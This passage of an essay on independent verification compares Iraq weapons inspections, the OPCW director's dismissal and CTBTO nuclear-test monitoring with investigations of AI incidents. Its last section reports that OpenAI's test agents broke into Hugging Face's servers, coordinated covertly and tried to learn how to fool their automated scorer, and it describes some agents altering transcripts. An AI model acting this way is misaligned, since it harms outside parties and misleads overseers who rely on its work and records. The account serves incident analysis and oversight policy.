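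The tubes were also poor material for centrifuges. A Department of Energy laboratory found that they could enrich uranium, but so inefficiently that Iraq would need 10,000 to 14,000 machines to make enough for one bomb a year. The CIA answered that Iraq would build what it could, even if it was not the best option. This was a reasonable argument that the tubes might have been for centrifuges, but it did not rule out rockets. In September 2002, the CIA rejected an officer's suggestion to get the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, because the agency had already decided what the tubes were for.

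Most of the agencies sided with the CIA in the October estimate, but the Department of Energy and the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the tubes. Less-informed agencies outvoted a better-informed one. The Department of Energy had the government's main nuclear expertise, while the majority included the National Security Agency, which specializes in intercepted communications, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which specializes in imagery.

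The CIA presented the dissents to senior officials in a way that made them easy to ignore. It stressed that everyone agreed the tubes *could* be used in centrifuges. In one assessment it attributed the rocket theory to "some" in the intelligence community, then quoted the Army's experts against it. Later it described the rocket explanation as a probable Iraqi "cover story". Administration officials also downplayed the dissents when making the case for war, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*.

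British dissenters were even less visible. The Iraq Inquiry (2016), chaired by John Chilcot, examined the British government's September 2002 dossier on Iraq's weapons. Experts on the Defence Intelligence Staff had questioned how certain some of its judgments were, and two put their reservations in writing. The inquiry found no evidence that other members of the Joint Intelligence Committee, which approved the dossier, knew of those written reservations.

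Unlike the intelligence agencies, the IAEA could go to Iraq and ask about the tubes. Its inspectors obtained design documents, purchase records, samples and committee minutes, and interviewed the Iraqis involved. They used this evidence to work out why the engineers had kept changing how precise the tubes had to be. On March 7, 2003, the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges, according to the United Nations (2003) record of the meeting. Warrick (2003), in *Some Evidence on Iraq Called Fake*, pointed out that President Bush had claimed the opposite in two major speeches.

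The Iraq Survey Group later agreed with the IAEA but found a few oddities. Shortly before the war, for instance, Iraq was accepting lower-quality tubes from its own factories while still trying to buy very precise ones abroad. The group attributed this largely to bureaucratic inefficiency and engineers' fear of their superiors.

### The Niger documents

In late 2001 and early 2002 a foreign intelligence service gave the CIA three reports about an agreement under which Niger would sell uranium to Iraq. In one of them, the service provided what it said was the exact text of the agreement, for 500 tons. In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome a set of documents that included the supposed agreement. The State Department's intelligence bureau soon told other agencies that it doubted the documents were genuine.

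The CIA did not examine the documents for months. Its officers in contact with the State Department had not kept copies, and its analysts did not ask for any until well after the State Department's warning. Meanwhile, the CIA and the DIA answered questions from the Pentagon and the White House without mentioning the doubts. In his State of the Union address in January 2003, Bush said the British government had learned that Iraq had recently sought uranium from Africa.

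The United States gave the documents to the IAEA in February, and ElBaradei announced on March 7 that they were not authentic. They contained forged signatures, misspelled words and wrong job titles, and one referred to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which a calendar shows was a Friday. The CIA wrote in *Iraq* (2003), dated March 11, that it did not dispute the IAEA's conclusion. It then concluded that the three original reports had also come from the forgeries, so the reports and the documents were not independent evidence. It withdrew the reports in April.

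This is probably the best argument in the case for an outside verifier. The IAEA was less attached to the claim and read the documents. It did not have better technology or secret information.

### What the inspectors could establish

The IAEA covered nuclear weapons. The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), led by Hans Blix, covered chemical and biological weapons and missiles. Both resumed inspections on November 27, 2002, after a four-year absence.

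By early March the IAEA had made 218 inspections at 141 sites. ElBaradei reported "no evidence or plausible indication" that Iraq had revived its nuclear program. He also said that industrial capacity at most Iraqi sites had deteriorated substantially over the previous four years, which would have made the program harder to restart.

By the end of February, UNMOVIC had 84 inspectors in Iraq and had made more than 550 inspections at about 350 sites. It had found no evidence of mobile germ plants or underground weapons factories. It checked Iraq's claims for itself, and had found empty chemical munitions and ruled that one type of Iraqi missile could fly farther than the permitted 150 kilometers. By March 7, Iraq had destroyed 34 of those missiles under UNMOVIC's supervision.

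But UNMOVIC could not show that Iraq had no chemical or biological weapons left. Iraq said it had destroyed its stocks in 1991 with no inspectors present, but it had not produced adequate records. It offered to measure how much anthrax it had dumped, but Blix pointed out that the results would be open to interpretation and that inspectors would still have to establish how much Iraq had made. UNMOVIC had asked to interview 38 people in private, and ten had agreed to its terms. Blix told the Security Council that resolving the main questions would take months.

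Blix later told the British inquiry that he, like most people, had felt in 2003 that Iraq still had weapons of mass destruction, according to The Conversation's *Chilcot scolds Britain's intelligence community for its role in the Iraq war*. His reports of finding none are more credible because they went against his own belief.

The two bodies got different results mostly because they had different questions to answer. The IAEA could test specific claims about tubes and documents, whereas UNMOVIC had to look for weapons that might be anywhere or might not exist. An AI verifier would have a problem similar to UNMOVIC's if a government claimed that a model had hidden copies of itself. The verifier could check a particular server but not search every computer in the world.

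### Why the findings did not stop the war

The invasion began less than two weeks after the March 7 meeting. The Iraq Inquiry found that Bush had chosen a policy of regime change at the end of 2001 and that the American government alone set the timing of the war. By the end of January, Prime Minister Tony Blair had accepted the American mid-March timetable, which did not allow for the months Blix said the inspectors needed.

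The two governments had also changed what they needed to prove. Blair said in January that inspectors did not have to find weapons, because if Iraq failed to cooperate fully, that would be reason enough for war. Powell told the Security Council on March 7 that the question was whether Iraq had made a genuine decision to disarm. If cooperation improved, as both Blix and ElBaradei reported, Powell could answer that only the threat of force had produced it. Few inspection results could have counted against such a claim.

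Powell's one good argument was that in 1991 the IAEA had been days away from deciding that Iraq had no nuclear program, and soon found out otherwise. The episode made American analysts determined not to be fooled again, and it was a reason to check the IAEA's work closely. But by 2003 the agency had published specific reasons for its conclusions, and Powell's only specific reply on the tubes was that a European country had evidence that they were too precise for rockets.

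In Britain, the Joint Intelligence Committee never formally reviewed its judgments after the inspectors reported, and neither it nor ministers considered that Iraq might have no banned weapons. When the inspectors found little, they took this as a sign that Iraq was good at hiding things. On February 20, Blix suggested to Blair that there might not be much to find. Blair replied that "even German and French intelligence" were sure there was. Blix said those services seemed unsure about the mobile plants. He was right to pick out that claim, which the Americans had originally got from Germany.

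The inquiry concluded that the war was not a last resort because diplomatic options remained. France, Germany and Russia had wanted inspections to continue. The United States and Britain could not win a majority on the Security Council for a resolution supporting force, and they invaded without one. The inspectors' findings gave other governments good reasons to oppose the war, but no finding could stop a government prepared to act alone.

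### Did politicians press the analysts?

The postwar inquiries were a kind of redundant verification, and they agreed on the basic failure. The Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2004 that the main claims were either overstated or unsupported by the underlying intelligence, according to NNBW's *Senate report condemns Iraq prewar intelligence*. The other American and British inquiries also found serious faults in how analysts had tested their assumptions.

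Investigators disagreed about whether politicians were to blame. The WMD Commission found no evidence of political pressure, and every analyst it asked denied changing a judgment because of it. The Los Angeles Times' *Question of Pressure Splits Panel* reported that Democrats on the Senate committee wrote a dissent accusing the administration of politicizing the analysis. When the committee published its last reports in 2008, its chairman, Jay Rockefeller, said the administration had presented intelligence as fact when it was "unsubstantiated, contradicted, or even non-existent", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Senate Committee Issues Reports on Pre-War Iraq Intel*. The senior Republican, Christopher Bond, and three colleagues called the work a waste of time and accused Democrats of "a partisan agenda", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate war report rebukes Bush,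 Cheney*.

The British inquiry found no evidence that Blair's office had improperly influenced the text of the dossier. But it also found that the intelligence had not established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons, although Blair wrote in the foreword that it had.

Analysts may also adjust their views without anyone telling them to. The Department of Energy rejected the tubes, the main evidence for a nuclear program, but still endorsed the conclusion. It did so partly because of the Niger reports, which no other agency gave much weight. Its representative told the WMD Commission that nobody had pressed the department, but also that it "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding its program. An inquiry that looks for orders or threats will find nothing in a case like this, even though the department's finding apparently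 did shift toward what the government wanted.

### The removal of José Bustani

The United States put blunt pressure on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty body that inspects chemical weapons and plants. José Bustani, a Brazilian, had been its director-general since 1997. In May 2000 its member states reappointed him by acclamation, a year early, for a second term running until May 2005. On February 28, 2002, the United States, a major contributor to the OPCW's budget, asked him to resign.

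Bustani refused. On March 21 the United States brought a no-confidence motion to the Executive Council, the smaller body that oversees the OPCW's work. The motion needed the support of two-thirds of all members and failed, with 17 votes for, five against and 18 abstentions. The United States then had the OPCW call a special session of all its member states, which dismissed him on April 22 by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The 48 were fewer than half of the states present, so the decision passed only because this vote, unlike the Council's, did not count abstentions.

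American officials accused Bustani of poor financial management, secrecy and damaging staff morale. The decision mentioned only a "lack of confidence" in him. Bustani said the member states had given in to political pressure and that the United States had threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed. He has also said Washington wanted him out because he was trying to bring Iraq into the chemical-weapons treaty, which would have meant OPCW inspections there and weakened the case for war.

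Bustani took the OPCW to the ILO Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment cases for many international organizations. The OPCW argued that his dismissal was a political decision that no court could review, and that states had reappointed him only because there was no other candidate. Bustani pointed out that they had found his replacement in two months. In *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered in July 2003, the tribunal ruled that the dismissal was unlawful. The judges called the stated reasons "extremely vague" and said that if member states could remove a director whenever they liked, international officials would be exposed to "pressures and to political change". They said a director might be removed for grave misconduct, but only after having a chance to answer the charges before an independent body.

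The judges found that the procedure was unfair and that the states acted at the "insistent request" of one member. They did not determine why that member wanted Bustani removed or whether the complaints about his management were true. They mentioned his allegation about funding but did not need to rule on it, and the judgment does not refer to Iraq.

Winning the case did not undo his dismissal, so the government that had demanded that the OPCW remove him still got what it wanted. He had not asked for his job back, and the ruling came 15 months after he lost it and four months after the invasion. The ILO Administrative Tribunal awarded him his lost pay and 50,000 euros in moral damages, which the OPCW had to pay.

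Pressing a body through its director is easier than persuading its inspectors one by one, and it can affect future findings because the next director knows what happened to the last one. A government that funds its own AI verifier could apply the same pressure by cutting the verifier's budget or dismissing its director early. If that verifier were the only one, no other body could publish an official contradiction. A fixed term offers little protection if the government can end it without a hearing, or if the courts take more than a year to respond.

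Several verifiers help only if they do not all depend on the same government. The United States was also the IAEA's largest funder in 2003, so a threat to the agency's budget would have been serious. ElBaradei nevertheless publicly contradicted two of the American government's main claims less than a year after Bustani's dismissal.

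## Suspected nuclear tests: one shared monitoring network, many analysts

The inspectors in Iraq both gathered and judged evidence, but the body that watches for secret nuclear tests leaves the verdict to governments. The United States has twice accused another country of a nuclear test based on a small tremor. Outside seismologists could show within days that the 1997 tremor, in the Russian Arctic, was far from Russia's test site. The 2026 accusation against China concerned a much weaker signal, and nobody has shown publicly what caused it.

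### Who does what

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It has not taken effect because eight of the 44 states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so, and a ninth, Russia, has withdrawn its ratification. The treaty's organization, the CTBTO, runs the treaty's monitoring network anyway. Of the 337 planned facilities, 307 are working (CTBTO, 2026). They detect seismic waves, underwater sound, very low-pitched sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases.

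The stations send their data to a center in Vienna. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, describes how the center turns seismic data into a list of events. Software flags any moment when the signal at a station suddenly rises above its recent average. It then searches for a place and time that would explain the detections at several stations. Analysts check the results and add events that the software missed. These additions make up about 40 percent of the final bulletin.

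Governments receive the bulletin and the underlying data through their own national data centers, such as Norway's NORSAR, a seismology foundation. The treaty leaves the final judgment about any event to the member states, so the CTBTO does not rule on whether somebody has cheated. University seismologists also study suspicious events, often with records from stations outside the network.

The monitoring network is a working example of an evidence pool, a common body of preserved data that every admitted verifier can examine. A Norwegian seismologist who doubts an American claim about a tremor can look at the same recording, whereas the Egyptian investigators of Flight 990 had to ask the Americans for radar records and did not always get them.

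### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

An underground explosion pushes rock outward in all directions, which mainly produces compressional waves, or P waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other and produce stronger shear waves, or S waves, which shake the ground from side to side. Analysts measure how strong the P waves are relative to the S waves and compare the result with past explosions and earthquakes in the same region. They also consider depth and location, because nobody can set off a bomb 20 kilometers underground, and a test under the open sea would require ships and drilling.

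Smaller events produce a usable signal at fewer stations, and background noise may hide one of their two waves. Some natural earthquakes also send strong P waves toward a particular station. Even a clear explosion may be a mine blast, since analysts cannot tell from seismic waves whether the explosive was nuclear. If radioactive debris escapes, it can prove that the explosion was nuclear.

The CTBTO says its network can identify nuclear tests of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 percent of the Hiroshima bomb. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. Larger natural events are easier to classify. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (2022) found that the waves from a magnitude 4.8 tremor near China's Lop Nur test site that year looked more like those of earlier earthquakes than those of nuclear tests.

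### The Kara Sea, 1997

On August 16, 1997, seismometers recorded a small tremor near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia has its nuclear test site. Russia was carrying out weapons-related experiments there at the time. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, CIA analysts told senior officials that the tremor was a nuclear explosion. The Washington Times published the suspicion on August 28. The Jamestown Foundation's *Moscow Denies Nuclear Test* (1997) reported that Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, called the tremor "an ordinary earthquake" under the Kara Sea that same day. He was probably right, but Russia would also have denied a real test.

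Seismologists could check his claim themselves. P waves travel faster than S waves, so the gap between their arrivals grows with distance. At typical speeds of 8 and 4.6 kilometers per second, every 100 kilometers adds about nine seconds. *The 16 August 1997 Novaya Zemlya seismic event* compares the gap at a station in northern Finland with the gaps from earlier nuclear tests. It places the event at least 80 kilometers east of the test site, which corresponds to a difference of about seven seconds in the gap. Adding data from a station on Svalbard puts the source under the Kara Sea, more than 100 kilometers southeast of the site.

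The waves' P-to-S ratio at high frequencies also fell within the range of the region's earthquakes and well outside that of its nuclear tests. Ringdal et al. (1997), at NORSAR, reported that they had "very quickly" confirmed the location beyond doubt but could not determine the depth. A depth of many kilometers would have ruled out an explosion. Even without a depth estimate, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) described a strong consensus among specialists in the United States, Britain, Norway and Canada that this was a small earthquake.

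The American government took much longer. Richards and Kim (1997) complained in *Nature* that State and Defense Department spokesmen were still citing "explosive characteristics" at the end of August, after seismologists had located the event. By mid-September a classified Air Force study had also concluded that the event was most likely an earthquake, according to Nilsen (1997), but later that month other officials were calling it "unresolved". *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation*, an October Washington Post article, reported two explanations for the delay: officials distrusted the Russian military, and the CIA and senior policymakers were reluctant to admit a mistake.

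George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, had meanwhile asked a panel of outside experts to review the case. On November 4 the CIA announced that the event was not nuclear and almost certainly had nothing to do with the experiments at the test site. The panel would not say for certain whether it was an earthquake or a conventional explosion. The panel was more cautious than the outside seismologists, but both groups agreed that the event was not nuclear, which was what mattered for the treaty.

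The suspicion had some basis, since the tremor coincided with weapons work. But the CIA took 80 days to withdraw it publicly, long after anyone with the data could have known the location was wrong. If a similar mistake about AI triggered emergency powers that only the government could end, those powers might last just as long.

### China, 2020

The second accusation came on February 6, 2026, when Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a secret nuclear test almost six years earlier, on June 22, 2020. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) calls this the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations under the treaty.

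China called the claim "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. The United States had a motive to make the claim, because President Trump had said in October 2025 that it would resume testing "on an equal basis" with others. China also had a motive to test. It has conducted only 45 known tests, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States, so its weapons designers would learn more from each new one.

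The CTBTO replied the same day that its network had detected nothing on June 22 with the characteristics of a nuclear test. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control expert, had also searched public seismic data and found no sign of one near the test site, according to Michigan Public (2026). But DiNanno had given only a date. On February 17 Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, added that the test took place at 9:18 a.m. Universal Time, had a magnitude of about 2.75 and was detected by a CTBTO network station in Makanchi, Kazakhstan.

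Others now had a specific claim to check, and the CTBTO confirmed that day that it had recorded "two very small seismic events", 12 seconds apart, in the area around Lop Nur. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and the CTBTO said its data alone were not enough to assess their cause with confidence. This is compatible with its first statement, which was about events that resembled a nuclear test, because these two were too weak to judge. Still, someone who wanted to discredit the organization could easily present the second statement as an admission that the first was wrong.

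NORSAR published its own analysis two days later. It found a small signal with strong P waves relative to its S waves, as an explosion might produce. But it warned that earthquakes can look the same, especially when the evidence comes from a single good station. It also could not locate the event precisely. It concluded that it could not "confirm or refute" the allegation.

Yeaw had been much surer. He said there was "very little possibility" it was anything but an explosion, according to Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026). Newsday reported that he called it "a probable explosion" in Geneva the following week and said the signals did not look like mining.

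### How large, and what kind?

DiNanno said China had hidden the test by decoupling, or setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy reaches the surrounding rock. The State Department estimates that the signal corresponds to 10 tons of TNT, according to *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), a paper from the German policy institute SWP. The actual yield would depend on how much the cavity weakened the signal. The table shows the yields implied by Liang and Kitov's reduction factors for several settings.

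| Setting of the explosion | Reduction in apparent yield | Actual yield if the signal looks like 10 tons |
|---|---|---|
| No decoupling | None | 10 tons |
| Tunnel-like cavity | 5 to 10 times | 50 to 100 tons |
| Large cavity in hard rock | 20 to 40 times | 200 to 400 tons |
| Cavity in a salt dome | Up to 70 times | Up to 700 tons |

China's known underground tests at Lop Nur were in granite and other rock, so the salt figure probably does not apply. SWP uses the factor of 20 to 40 and argues that a yield of 200 to 400 tons strongly suggests a nuclear explosion. This reasoning is circular, because the yield is that large only if somebody decoupled the explosion, and the main reason to think somebody did is the suspicion that it was a nuclear test. Without that assumption, a few tons of ordinary explosive could have produced the signal, as the independent analyst Christopher Wright told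 Science.

SWP also treats the second tremor as the collapse of the cavity left by the blast. Such collapses happen, but the coordinates that the CTBTO published for the two tremors are almost 60 kilometers apart. If the coordinates are right, that is much too far for a bomb and its own cavity. Coordinates for such weak events may be badly off, so they do not rule out a collapse, but they do not support one either.

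Kitov reprocessed the network's archived data for June 21 to 23, 2020, with a more sensitive method that looks for signals shaped like those of known events. He found 30 possible events in the region, while the official bulletin had only one, a magnitude 3.9 tremor that he considers too strong to be the alleged test. The timing of the 30 suggests that most came from mines and other industry. Kitov does not single out the 9:18 signal, and analysts have not reviewed the automatic detections.

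It does show how many small events an analyst has to choose from. Ten a day would be about 3,650 a year. If 1 percent of them resembled explosions by chance (an invented figure), this region alone would produce about 36 suspicious-looking events a year. An analyst who already suspects a test on a particular day needs to take this into account, or they may mistake an ordinary tremor for confirmation.

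Even if someone proved that a nuclear device was involved, states could still disagree about whether the treaty had been violated. The United States interprets the treaty as banning any self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. Lewis points out that the text does not define an explosion, so China and Russia may think very small chain reactions are allowed.

Several kinds of evidence could narrow the possibilities. Paul Richards, one of the seismologists who criticized the official account in 1997, told Science that China surely has better recordings from its own stations, which it mostly keeps from outsiders. American intelligence may have intercepted messages or collected radioactive debris, but Yeaw declined to tell NPR whether there was any evidence beyond the seismic data. If the treaty were in force, inspectors could visit the site and use gravity and electrical sensors to look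 for hidden cavities.

The dispute had not been settled by autumn. SWP wrote in August that the American yield estimate still had no conclusive independent verification. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reported that on September 30 the United States set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to mimic a decoupled test and learn to recognize one. In early October the United States was pressing China to agree to reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026). A visit might reveal a cavity at Lop Nur, but establishing what was done there in 2020 would be harder.

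Leaving the finding unresolved is right here, though frustrating. With a single national body, the public would have had only Yeaw's near-certainty and China's denial. NORSAR could use the shared data to separate the plausible part of the American claim from the part that went beyond the evidence.

### Could AI incidents have an evidence pool?

Nuclear-test monitoring works as well as it does partly because neither the accuser nor the accused controls the main sensors. The station at Makanchi, for example, is in Kazakhstan and sends its data to Vienna. There is little comparable monitoring for AI incidents. The developer and the victim hold most of the records, so an evidence pool would have to obtain copies from parties with a stake in the result.

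Shared control does not remove all political pressure. SWP noted in August that the United States had not yet paid its 2026 contribution to the CTBTO. A country that dislikes the network's findings could withhold money from it, as the United States allegedly threatened to do to the chemical-weapons inspectors.

The CTBTO also keeps its data. Kitov could apply a newer method to recordings from 2020 because the network had stored them before anyone outside government knew they would matter. AI logs are easier to copy than almost any physical evidence, but companies may delete them on a schedule or never record the relevant actions. Unlike an earthquake, which nobody can repeat, an AI model can be run again, perhaps hundreds of times, if an investigator has the original model and its settings. The investigator can't do this if the developer has altered or retired the model without saving a copy.

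Estimating error rates is a bigger problem. Seismologists can test their methods on records of thousands of earthquakes and hundreds of underground nuclear tests whose date and place are known, and on chemical explosions they set off themselves. The CTBTO can therefore state the explosion size below which its findings become unreliable. AI investigators have no similar collection of incidents with confirmed causes. Staged incidents could supply some, although real attackers may behave differently.

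The last requirement is enough experts outside the governments concerned. Seismologists in many countries make a living studying earthquakes, so the experts who questioned the Kara Sea claim did not depend on nuclear monitoring for their income. They are not entirely separate from the official system, though. A scientific adviser at NORSAR also leads a task in the CTBTO's working group on verification, and the two organizations may share methods and therefore mistakes. The work can also be risky. *US expert on underground nuclear tests held in China for 18 months* (Valerio and McCarthy, 2026) reports that China has held Youlin Chen, an American seismologist who has studied underground nuclear tests, since November 2024 on spying charges.

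Part of such a profession already exists for AI. Computer-security specialists have investigated break-ins for decades, and most of their skills still apply when the intruder is an AI agent. Far fewer people know how to work out why a model behaved as it did, and many of them depend on the developers.

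## OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026: outside investigators admitted by the developer

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' records. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The researchers had no legal powers and could examine only what OpenAI agreed to show them. Anthropic promised METR broader access in September, after finding that its own models had attacked outside systems during tests.

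### Tracing the attack to OpenAI

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It had records of more than 17,000 events and was confident that an autonomous AI system had carried out the entire attack. But it did not know which model the attacker had used or whether a developer hosted it. It reported the attack to law enforcement and brought in forensic specialists.

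Hugging Face also had trouble analyzing its own logs, because the commercial AI services it tried first had safeguards that could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked its requests. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model with freely available weights that it could run on its own machines.

OpenAI describes in its later technical report how it found the connection. It contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached its data. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd behavior in one of its cybersecurity tests. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. On July 20 they asked Hugging Face about the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own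 investigation. OpenAI told the public on July 21.

The matching credentials are the best evidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible. They appeared in two companies' separate records, and a match was against OpenAI's interests.

OpenAI might have caught the agents before they reached Hugging Face. On June 27 an alert led its staff to a test in which agents were using a shared message board without permission, and the staff on duty decided they did not need to stop it. On July 5 OpenAI took a compromised system offline but resumed cybersecurity tests two days later. OpenAI had the best evidence all along, but the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood what the agents' messages meant.

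More details followed over the next five weeks. On July 27 Hugging Face published a timeline of about 17,600 actions between July 9 and 13, according to Elastic, a security-software company. The next day OpenAI added that its models had also broken into accounts on other platforms, as House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) noted in a letter about the case. The METR–Redwood report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimated how many agents had taken part.

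| Date in 2026 | Account | What it added or corrected |
|---|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face's disclosure | An AI system had carried out the attack; source unknown |
| July 21 | OpenAI's announcement | The agents were OpenAI's own |
| July 27 | Hugging Face's timeline | About 17,600 actions over five days |
| July 28 | OpenAI's update | The agents had also broken into accounts on other platforms |
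| August | OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference | Agents had used message boards since May, and they broke into more of OpenAI's own systems after July 13 |
| August 26 | OpenAI's technical report | Details of earlier alerts and of how OpenAI traced the attack |
| August 26 | METR–Redwood report | About 1,200 agents communicated and about 700 attacked, mainly to learn how the test worked out their scores |

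Hugging Face counted the attacker's actions, while the outside team counted agents and the more than 70,000 messages and files the agents sent one another, so the numbers do not conflict.

The two reports of August 26 differ in emphasis on the agents' motive. OpenAI wrote that the agents thought Hugging Face might have material and solutions for their test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were less interested in the answers than in learning how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Many of the agents already believed their tasks were impossible. The outsiders' finding was a useful addition, because an agent that tries to fool its scorer is more worrying than one that looks for the answers.

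### Six days at OpenAI

The outside team agreed terms with OpenAI on July 29, eight days after OpenAI's announcement. The plan was for two days on site, but OpenAI invited the team back twice in August, for a total of six days.

OpenAI set the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13, and almost all the transcripts the team reviewed dated from July 7 or later. The seven questions listed in the agreement covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed to their behavior.

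OpenAI had asked for the question about the test. The question was fair, because the test's designers estimated that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs were impossible to break into in the intended way, and agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. But it was also the question most likely to produce an answer that spread the blame.

The agreement excluded the activity since May, the later break-in at OpenAI, the extent of the security damage, the effectiveness of the safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. The team also did not examine how the behavior arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, although METR had earlier recommended that such investigations cover both.

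The team therefore could not ask why OpenAI's staff had let the June test continue, which may be the most embarrassing question for the company. OpenAI hired CrowdStrike, a security firm, to check key findings, but CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI's lawyers.

The team took no payment, in line with METR's usual policy, but OpenAI gave it free use of its models, and the investigation used about $400,000 worth. An outsider without OpenAI's help would have had to pay for that usage. OpenAI also raised the team's usage limit tenfold and removed safeguards that had blocked some of the analysis, an obstacle Hugging Face had also met.

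OpenAI could redact anything not already public, except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. It let the team quote 30 passages of the agents' reasoning word for word, while the private version of the report had more than 100. It also removed some figures and background on how it had trained and used the main model. The team stated that, apart from the cuts noted in the report, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. The team also edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

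OpenAI drew on the team's findings for its own report, but the team did not see that report before publication and had agreed not to check its claims.

### What the outside team could check

On its first two visits, the team worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. A developer could hide a lot by selecting transcripts this way. The team described the gap in its drafts, and OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts found with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The two sets overlapped, so the team had about 1,300 transcripts altogether.

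To test whether its set of transcripts was complete, the team took 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. It concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the board's activity. Other investigators could copy this check, but it is limited because both the messages and the transcripts came from OpenAI. Agents had also altered parts of some transcripts, apparently only as small trials, and the team could not rule out changes it had missed.

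The extra visits corrected at least one misunderstanding. The agents' messages often mentioned "PHASEONE", which the team took for a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. On the third visit, the team learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had assigned work to hundreds of others.

The team also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. But it could not search OpenAI's systems directly, and it had no access to the internal research model behind about 95 percent of the agents in the attack. It therefore could not rerun the episode to see whether the model would do the same thing. OpenAI said it had also cut off its own researchers' access to the model.

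Many transcripts were far too long for a person to read, so the team gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Wijk and colleagues called these agents "often-unreliable". One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, which the team could only spot-check. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reviewing, and one failed to make clear that the behavior it reviewed had been malicious and deceptive.

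GPT-5.6 Sol was also an awkward choice because it had taken part in the attack, making up about 5 percent of the agents. The team noticed no lies in its analysis but was not confident that it would have detected them. Hugging Face had used a different company's model on its own logs, so a fault specific to OpenAI's model would not have affected Hugging Face's timeline. Repeating part of the transcript analysis with another company's model would have been a sensible precaution, although OpenAI might not have let its transcripts leave the company.

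The count of 1,200 agents is probably sound, because a plain text search found almost that many. The figure of 700 attackers depends more on how the AI analysts interpreted each agent's actions, so its margin of error should be wider.

### Worrying about the next invitation

Wijk and colleagues disclosed that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and that this concern affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and negotiations over redactions. They said they nevertheless "stand by our substantive claims and conclusions".

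Both statements may well be true. A team can soften its wording without changing a finding, and the published report is not gentle, since it describes hundreds of agents joining an attack they recognized as unethical. But readers cannot tell which judgment calls the concern affected, or what the team would have written if it had not expected to work with a developer again.

Critics objected mainly to OpenAI's control over the process. Common Dreams quoted two experts, Arnold and Llerena, who said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so "at OpenAI’s discretion and with its consent". They called for a federal body that could compel documents and testimony and work with outside experts such as METR.

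Senator Josh Hawley opened his own investigation and gave OpenAI until October 1 to answer 16 questions, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless" and complained that its report had "redacted many important details". His main charge was that OpenAI kept testing after it noticed a problem, a decision the outside team had agreed not to examine.

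The first argument for voluntary access is that there was no alternative. Arnold and Llerena themselves said that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate. The outside team started work 16 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, while OpenAI was still collecting data, and published four weeks later. The NTSB, by comparison, took almost 18 months to draft its report on Flight 990. OpenAI also gave the team more time and more records than it had first offered. A company facing a subpoena might have waited for its lawyers to review the records and then handed over only what the law required.

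These arguments are compatible. Voluntary access was much better than nothing in August 2026, but it worked because OpenAI had already admitted responsibility and wanted to seem open. A developer that denied an emergency claim would have less reason to invite investigators, and nobody could have forced it to. Legal powers might make invitations more common, if developers would rather choose an investigator early than wait for an official one.

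### Anthropic's four incidents

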